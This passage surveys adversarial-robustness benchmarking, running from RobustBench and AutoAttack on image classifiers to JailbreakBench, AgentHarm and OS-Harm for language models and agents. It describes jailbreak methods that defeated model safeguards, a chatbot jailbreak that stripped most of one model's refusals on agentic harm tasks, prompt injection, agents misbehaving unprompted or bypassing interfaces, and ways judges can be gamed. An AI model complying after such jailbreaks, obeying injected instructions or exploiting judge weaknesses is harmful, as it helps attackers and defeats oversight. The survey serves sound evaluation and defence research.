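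RobustBench fixes the datasets and budgets. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet. The ImageNet test uses a fixed sample of 5,000 images to save time. CIFAR-10 also has an ℓ2 leaderboard with a budget of 0.5. Separate leaderboards cover common corruptions such as fog and blur, which involve no attacker.

Models must meet three conditions:

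- Their gradients must not be zero in general. A network that first rounds the pixel values has a zero gradient almost everywhere, so the attacker needs either a black-box attack, which is usually weaker, or a substitute gradient worked out for that defence.
- They must be deterministic. If the same image can get different answers, robust accuracy itself needs a new definition, and averaging over many runs does not always produce a strong attack.
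- They must not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Some defences search for a cleaned-up version of each image first, and computing a gradient through such a search is very expensive or impossible.

Designers must also publish a paper and give the organisers the trained network. One evaluation of a large CIFAR-10 network took almost 12 hours on a single graphics processor. The result varied little across four random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.016 points.

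Next to AutoAttack's result, the leaderboard lists the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure that any attack has achieved. If Square Attack lowers a network's robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, an automatic warning appears that AutoAttack may be unreliable for that network. The warning relies on one of the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues had listed.

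The project also includes the Model Zoo, a library from which anyone can load a trained network with two lines of code. By 2021 it held more than 80 networks. Until then, researchers had tested new attacks mostly on the same two or three robust networks, where new attacks could improve little on existing ones. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the best attack was only 0.03 points ahead of the second best.

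The library also let Croce and colleagues look for side effects of robust training. Most ℓ∞-robust networks were underconfident. Their predicted probabilities were off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for an ordinary network, although a simple rescaling removed much of the difference. Robustness also varied widely between classes and was especially low for deer under ℓ∞ attacks.

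### Three results that adaptive attacks corrected

The warning came from one defence, k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the network's output jumps as the image changes. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%. FAB failed on every image, while Square Attack improved on the gradient attacks by more than 10 points. Croce and colleagues therefore gave Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one, which lowered the figure to 7.40%. AutoAttack had revealed most of the overestimate, but its figure was still more than twice the corrected one.

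A defence from 2021 added a neural ODE, a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation, to a strong adversarially trained network. The equation was supposed to make small disturbances die out. The defence had 71.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have beaten every other entry of that year by more than four points. But an attacker could make adversarial examples on the original network and then try them on the defended one. Together with AutoAttack, these examples lowered the figure to 64.20%, according to RobustBench, which is below the original network's 66.56%.

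The most recent case is *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which modifies a network after training. Before each activation function, it replaces every value close to the average for its channel with the average itself. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information but give an attacker something to exploit. Under AutoAttack, this improved the best networks on four leaderboards. The organisers then ran Auto-PGD with a substitute gradient for the replacement step. These are the robust accuracies from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 page, its CIFAR-100 page and a copy of the project's documentation at Ecosyste.ms (*robustbench*), a site that tracks open-source software:

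| Leaderboard | Original network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

The improvement disappeared in all four cases. Amini and colleagues had acknowledged that MeanSparse masks gradients, but wrote that their own adaptive attack reduced the gain only slightly and that the network also did better against black-box attacks. They had chosen how many values to replace to maximise accuracy under attack, which can favour settings that hinder the attack over settings that make the network more robust.

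The automatic warning didn't help here. RobustBench shows the warning for k-Winners-Take-All and the neural ODE but not for MeanSparse, so Square Attack evidently found little that the gradient attacks had missed. MeanSparse also satisfied the rule on gradients, because the gradient still passes through values further from the average.

None of the corrections needed a new kind of attack. More restarts, a copy of the network without the defence, and a substitute gradient were all familiar techniques by 2018, but someone had to examine each defence to decide which technique to try. AutoAttack has been much more reliable for networks with plain adversarial training, where other attacks have corrected its CIFAR-10 figures by at most 0.13 points.

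### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

These are some of the record holders on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255:

| Year | Approach | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
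| 2023 | 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images and a still larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

An ordinary network is 94.78% accurate without an attack and 0% accurate with one. Most of the progress since 2018 has come from more data and larger networks, and the basic method is still adversarial training.

The 2024 record belongs to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know how far more computing power could take this approach. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula to the resulting loss. For generated images as good as real ones, it is

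L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains however large they get.

The formula indicated that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of the size reached 71.59%, about one point above the old record. But the formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, which is about where they put human performance. Reaching that level would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their record run, which they equate to 25,000 modern processors working for 3,000 years. An extrapolation this long is very uncertain, but it suggests that scale alone will not bring models to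 human performance.

To find out why accuracy should level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 altered test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team tried to classify these images and averaged about 64%. Human accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46% if they got all the other images right. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or even changed it into a different one. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

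Croce and colleagues had taken their budgets from earlier work, assuming that no allowed change would alter the correct answer. If the 727 judgements are right, that assumption fails for about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test images when the attack targets a very robust network. Leaving those images out raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so a large gap remains. But three people from the research team are a very small sample, and because the attack targeted the network, images designed to fool people might have fooled them more often.

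The 73.71% result was still in first place on a copy of the leaderboard page saved in April 2026. This is weak evidence that nobody has done better, because the newest entries on the page date from 2024. According to Ecosyste.ms, the project's code had not changed for five months as of the end of August 2025. The leaderboard remains online, but new results no longer seem to arrive regularly.

### Objections to the benchmark

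In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argued that AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because a simple detector can spot the altered images. Their detector breaks an image into its spatial frequencies and passes the result to a standard classifier. On CIFAR-10 it caught every image altered by AutoAttack, but missed 53% of those altered by DeepFool and 43% of those altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, two older methods that look for the smallest change that fools the model. AutoAttack's changes became easier to detect at higher resolutions, so Lorenz and colleagues doubted that results on tiny images generalise well to practical applications.

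The experiment has two weaknesses. Lorenz and colleagues attacked an ordinary network, which a tiny change can fool, so an attack that uses more of its budget than necessary will stand out. Against a robust network, every method would need larger changes. They also never let the attacker take the detector into account, although a detector is itself a defence and needs an adaptive test like any other. More fundamentally, robust accuracy measures whether any allowed change causes an error, detectable or not. The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found are a better argument that 8/255 is too large for CIFAR-10.

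One objection to the admission rules is that they exclude whole families of defences, such as randomised smoothing. This method classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, and it can give mathematical guarantees. According to RobustBench's own description, defences outside the rules seldom help, but such methods are an exception. Croce and colleagues conceded that the rules could discourage some research, but replied that a reliable common test was impossible without them. They promised to relax the rules once good standard attacks on the excluded defences existed. MeanSparse supports their caution, because it met all three conditions and AutoAttack still overestimated its robustness by about two points.

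Another objection concerns the ℓp threat model. Croce and colleagues called robustness to small ℓp changes necessary but not sufficient, and warned that a good score does not make a model safe to deploy. In an example from the project's documentation, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 74.4% of images with heavy fog, while three ℓ∞-robust networks correctly classified only 22.0% to 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training does help on average across all the common corruptions.

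Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied how far even the best networks are from human perception. They started from random noise and changed it until a network classified it as, for example, a cat with at least 90% confidence. Then they measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20 by similar measures. If the images that the network classifies as cats fill almost the whole space, every picture of a dog has one close by.

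Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack had fewer such directions, but even the most robust had far more than the figure for photographs. The comparison is somewhat uneven because photographs are only a small part of what a person would recognise as a cat. Still, a network at the top of the leaderboard can classify an image that looks like noise to a person as an animal with high confidence.

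## From image classifiers to language models, 2024 to 2026

In EPFL's *Can we convince AI to answer harmful requests?* (2024), Andriushchenko said that his thesis work led to his research on language models. In a September 2025 talk, *AI Safety and Alignment Group*, he grouped his research by purpose. He listed Square Attack under evaluation methods, with the attacks he later developed against language models, and RobustBench under benchmarks, with the newer JailbreakBench, AgentHarm and OS-Harm.

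Companies train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion used random search to help defeat the safeguards of the leading models of that time. They chose random search partly because it had worked against vision models. No single attack worked on every model, so language models had no counterpart to AutoAttack. Andriushchenko told EPFL that anyone who only runs existing attacks will usually overestimate robustness by a wide margin, much as the designers of image defences had done.

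### JailbreakBench beside RobustBench

Five of the researchers behind RobustBench, including Andriushchenko and Croce, also worked on its closest relative. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, built their leaderboard on RobustBench's code, but most of what lies behind it had to change:

| | RobustBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Thousands of labelled images | 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests |
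| What the attacker controls | Pixel values, within a fixed budget | The text of the prompt, at any length |
| What counts as a failure | Any class but the correct one | An answer that a judge model considers harmful |
| Standard attack | AutoAttack | None |
| Shared material | Trained networks | Attack prompts and the models' answers |
| Main result | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |

The harmful requests fall into ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Each request is paired with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, one request asks for a business model for a fake charity, and the harmless version asks for a description of businesses that have illegally used donations. A model could avoid giving harmful answers by refusing everything, so Chao and colleagues flag any defence that refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests. Llama-2, an open model from Meta,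 refused over 60% of them even without an added defence.

JailbreakBench stores the prompts, the answers, the judge's verdicts and the number of queries for each attack. Researchers had often withheld their prompts for fear of misuse, so others could not check the reported success rates. Chao and colleagues published the prompts, arguing that the code for most attacks was already public and that developers could use the stored prompts to train more resistant models.

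To choose a judge, they compared six candidates on 300 exchanges. Three experts had labelled 200 of these, agreeing about 95% of the time. The other 100 were harmless examples from an existing test. A simple rule that looks for fixed phrases matched the correct label in 56.0% of cases, compared with 90.3% for GPT-4 and 90.7% for Llama-3-70B. They chose Llama-3-70B because its weights are public, so it can't change without notice. It wrongly flagged 11.6% of the harmless answers and missed 5.5% of the harmful ones.

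JailbreakBench standardises the defences but leaves the choice of attack open, because a good attack has to suit the defence. Chao and colleagues tested defences with prompts that had worked on the undefended models, and noted that this gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

### What the differences do to a standard test

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why text has no obvious equivalent of a pixel budget. The correct label of an image depends on what the image shows. An attacker who replaces a cat with a dog has not fooled the classifier, so the budget has to keep the cat recognisable. A rule against harmful answers is supposed to hold for every input, so the attacker doesn't have to preserve anything in the input. But without a limit, a tester can't say which attacks a defence ought to withstand, and two defences are hard to compare if one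 faced a more inventive attacker. Some successful attacks also mean little, as when a model repeats harmful text that the user supplied and the user learns nothing new.

Finding strong attacks is also harder for language models. AutoAttack mostly follows gradients, which are harder to use on text because text consists of separate units and no formula expresses how harmful an answer is. Rando and colleagues wrote that human experts still found stronger attacks than automated methods. Human attacks are harder to standardise in a benchmark than an automated program, because a skilled person's effort can vary from one defence to the next.

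When the correct label is known, every attack success is real, but a judge can count successes that never happened. If an attack gets harmful answers to 10 of 100 requests, a judge with the error rates Chao and colleagues measured would count about 20 successes, half of them false. If the true number were 90, it would count about 86. The distortion is greatest for the best-defended models, although it is probably smaller in practice because a plain refusal is easy to recognise.

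Repeated attempts make this worse. If a judge wrongly flags just 1% of harmless answers, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at a request has a 63% chance of at least one apparent success, even against a model that never gives a harmful answer. A defence can also benefit from the judge's mistakes. Rando and colleagues point out that a filter similar to the judge may score almost perfectly because both overlook the same harmful answers. JailbreakBench therefore bars attacks and defences from using its judge.

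Anyone can repeat a test on RobustBench's stored networks years later, but two of the four models in JailbreakBench were OpenAI services, which the company could change at any time. One handwritten prompt that had circulated online succeeded on 90% of the requests with Vicuna, an open model, but on none with the OpenAI models. Chao and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably blocked the prompt. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company has made its model more robust or has only blocked a known prompt. JailbreakBench's stored answers at least show how a service behaved on the day of the test.

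Unlike robust accuracy, which covers all the attacks tried so far on a model, an attack success rate covers one attack on one model. In JailbreakBench, for example, one automated attack on Llama-2 succeeded on 0% of requests and another on 90%. JailbreakBench also has only 100 requests, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is too large to detect differences of a fraction of a point, like those between some RobustBench entries.

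Tim Beyer, Simon Geisler and others have reached similar conclusions. According to abstracts on Mila's *Portrait de Leo Schwinn*, they argued that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judging can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. A related project, ReliableBench, selects requests that judges assess more consistently. This makes the verdict a little more like a known label, but it leaves out the harder cases.

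### AgentHarm and OS-Harm

The next two benchmarks test agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or a web browser and carry out several steps on their own. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment, expanded to 440 by varying the detail and adding hints. The tools are simulated, so running the tasks harms nobody.

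AgentHarm relies much less on a judge than JailbreakBench does. In one task, the agent must order a forged passport. A program checks whether it used the right tools in the right order and emailed the right address. The judge decides only whether the email asks for a passport with the correct personal details. Such checks make scoring more like image classification, where the correct labels are known, but they can miss valid ways of completing the task that the designers did not foresee.

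The harm score gives partial credit for each check the agent passes, so an agent may score low because it refused or because it was incompetent. Harmless versions of the tasks help distinguish the two. Andriushchenko and colleagues also keep 30% of the tasks private, in case developers train their models on the public ones.

The original scores are now out of date. Without a jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 scored 82.2% and refused 1.1% of the tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13.5% and refused 85.2%. A jailbreak designed for chatbots raised Claude's score to 68.7%. On the tasks it no longer refused, Claude scored 81.9%, almost the same as its 82% on harmless tasks. The jailbreak therefore removed most of Claude's refusals without making it less capable.

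AgentHarm was still in use in 2026, when xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* reported a violation rate of 30% on it without jailbreaks, compared with 0% on xAI's own test of harmful chat requests. Training a model to refuse in conversation evidently still did not ensure that it would refuse as an agent. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) had listed AgentHarm "answer rates" of 14% and 4% for two versions of an earlier model, but xAI may have calculated these differently.

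*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) used AgentHarm to compare defences and found that all of them made agents refuse many more harmless tasks. It combines the score B on harmless tasks with the harm score H in a single number,

HS = 2B(1 − H) / (B + 1 − H).

An agent scores zero if it refuses everything (B = 0) or completes every harmful task (H = 1). RobustBench shows the same trade-off by reporting accuracy with and without an attack separately, without weighting them.

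OS-Harm tests agents that operate a whole desktop computer. It has 150 tasks of three kinds: a user deliberately asks for something harmful, someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads (a prompt injection), or the agent misbehaves on its own. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) reused its recorded runs, which people had labelled, in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*. Among the 147 runs they could compare, harm occurred in 41 of 50 misuse runs, 12 of 50 injection runs and 8 of 47 misbehaviour runs. These figures describe older agents, but the recordings remain useful for testing judges.

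A judge that read only the record of the agent's actions found 67% of the harms, and another that inspected the state of the computer afterwards found 64%. Raising an alarm whenever either judge did caught 77%, because the two miss different harms. For example, if an agent sends a file to a mailing list as the user asked, the record looks harmless unless someone checks the list and finds an outsider on it. But the judge that inspected the computer also raised more false alarms, on 14 of 86 harmless runs compared with 6 for the judge that read the record. Humans labelled the runs from the record of actions, which may have favoured the judge that read the same record.

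*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) presents a benchmark that adopts OS-Harm's definition of harm but uses only tasks in which the user's instruction is harmless. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a new version of the desktop environment behind OS-Harm, includes an analysis of unsafe behaviour by two 2026 models. Claude Opus 4.7 was much more likely than GPT-5.5 to bypass the visible interface, mainly because it tended to change the system directly. Andriushchenko states on his Foresight Institute page that DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute have used benchmarks he co-authored.

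### Is the field making progress?

Rando and colleagues, including JailbreakBench co-author Florian Tramèr, doubt that this work is producing progress. They argue that researchers spent a decade on small pixel changes without solving the problem, even though it was precisely defined. They think problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate, so another decade of work could achieve even less.

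RobustBench's history partly supports their pessimism, since even its best networks remain far from human performance. But the networks did improve a great deal, and researchers could recognise this because everyone had used the same budget and the same attack. The history therefore supports their pessimism less strongly than their recommendation to study narrow, formal problems like the pixel budget when the aim is scientific understanding. They also want researchers to say whether a paper has that aim or exposes a real security flaw.

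Rando and colleagues also discuss several opposing views. One is that the field looks less successful only because it has moved from a toy problem to the real one. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because a language model only has to avoid certain answers altogether, while an image classifier must recognise guacamole in some pictures and not in others. They reply that it is hard even to define what the model must avoid, since the same knowledge can take many forms, including answers to questions that are each harmless on their own.

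The most practical objection is that newer models are harder to jailbreak. They accept that this may be true on average, but say worst-case security has barely improved. The average matters a great deal for most products because it determines how often users run into harmful answers. The worst case matters more as models become capable of serious damage, since a determined attacker needs only one success.

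In his 2025 talk, Andriushchenko asked what a meaningful robustness guarantee for a language model would look like. His 2017 theorem with Hein required two things that jailbreaks lack: a measure of distance between inputs, and a decision that should stay the same within a given distance. Rando and colleagues mention a toy version of the problem in which attackers are limited to a piece of text of fixed length. Even then, 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10^100 combinations, too many to check individually. A proof would also need a formal definition of harm, and if a judge model supplied it, the guarantee would include the judge's mistakes.

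### Priorities in 2026

Andriushchenko's own work has moved further from image classifiers. He was one of three chapter leads for the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 and oversaw its sections on current and future capabilities, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs contribute to the International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). His group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems studies the alignment of autonomous agents, rigorous evaluation, and how models generalise from their training data.

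The priorities listed on Maksym Andriushchenko's page at MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, begin with the risks of automating AI research and the bottlenecks to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. They also include automating safety research and measuring how well agents handle long tasks, but not adversarial examples.
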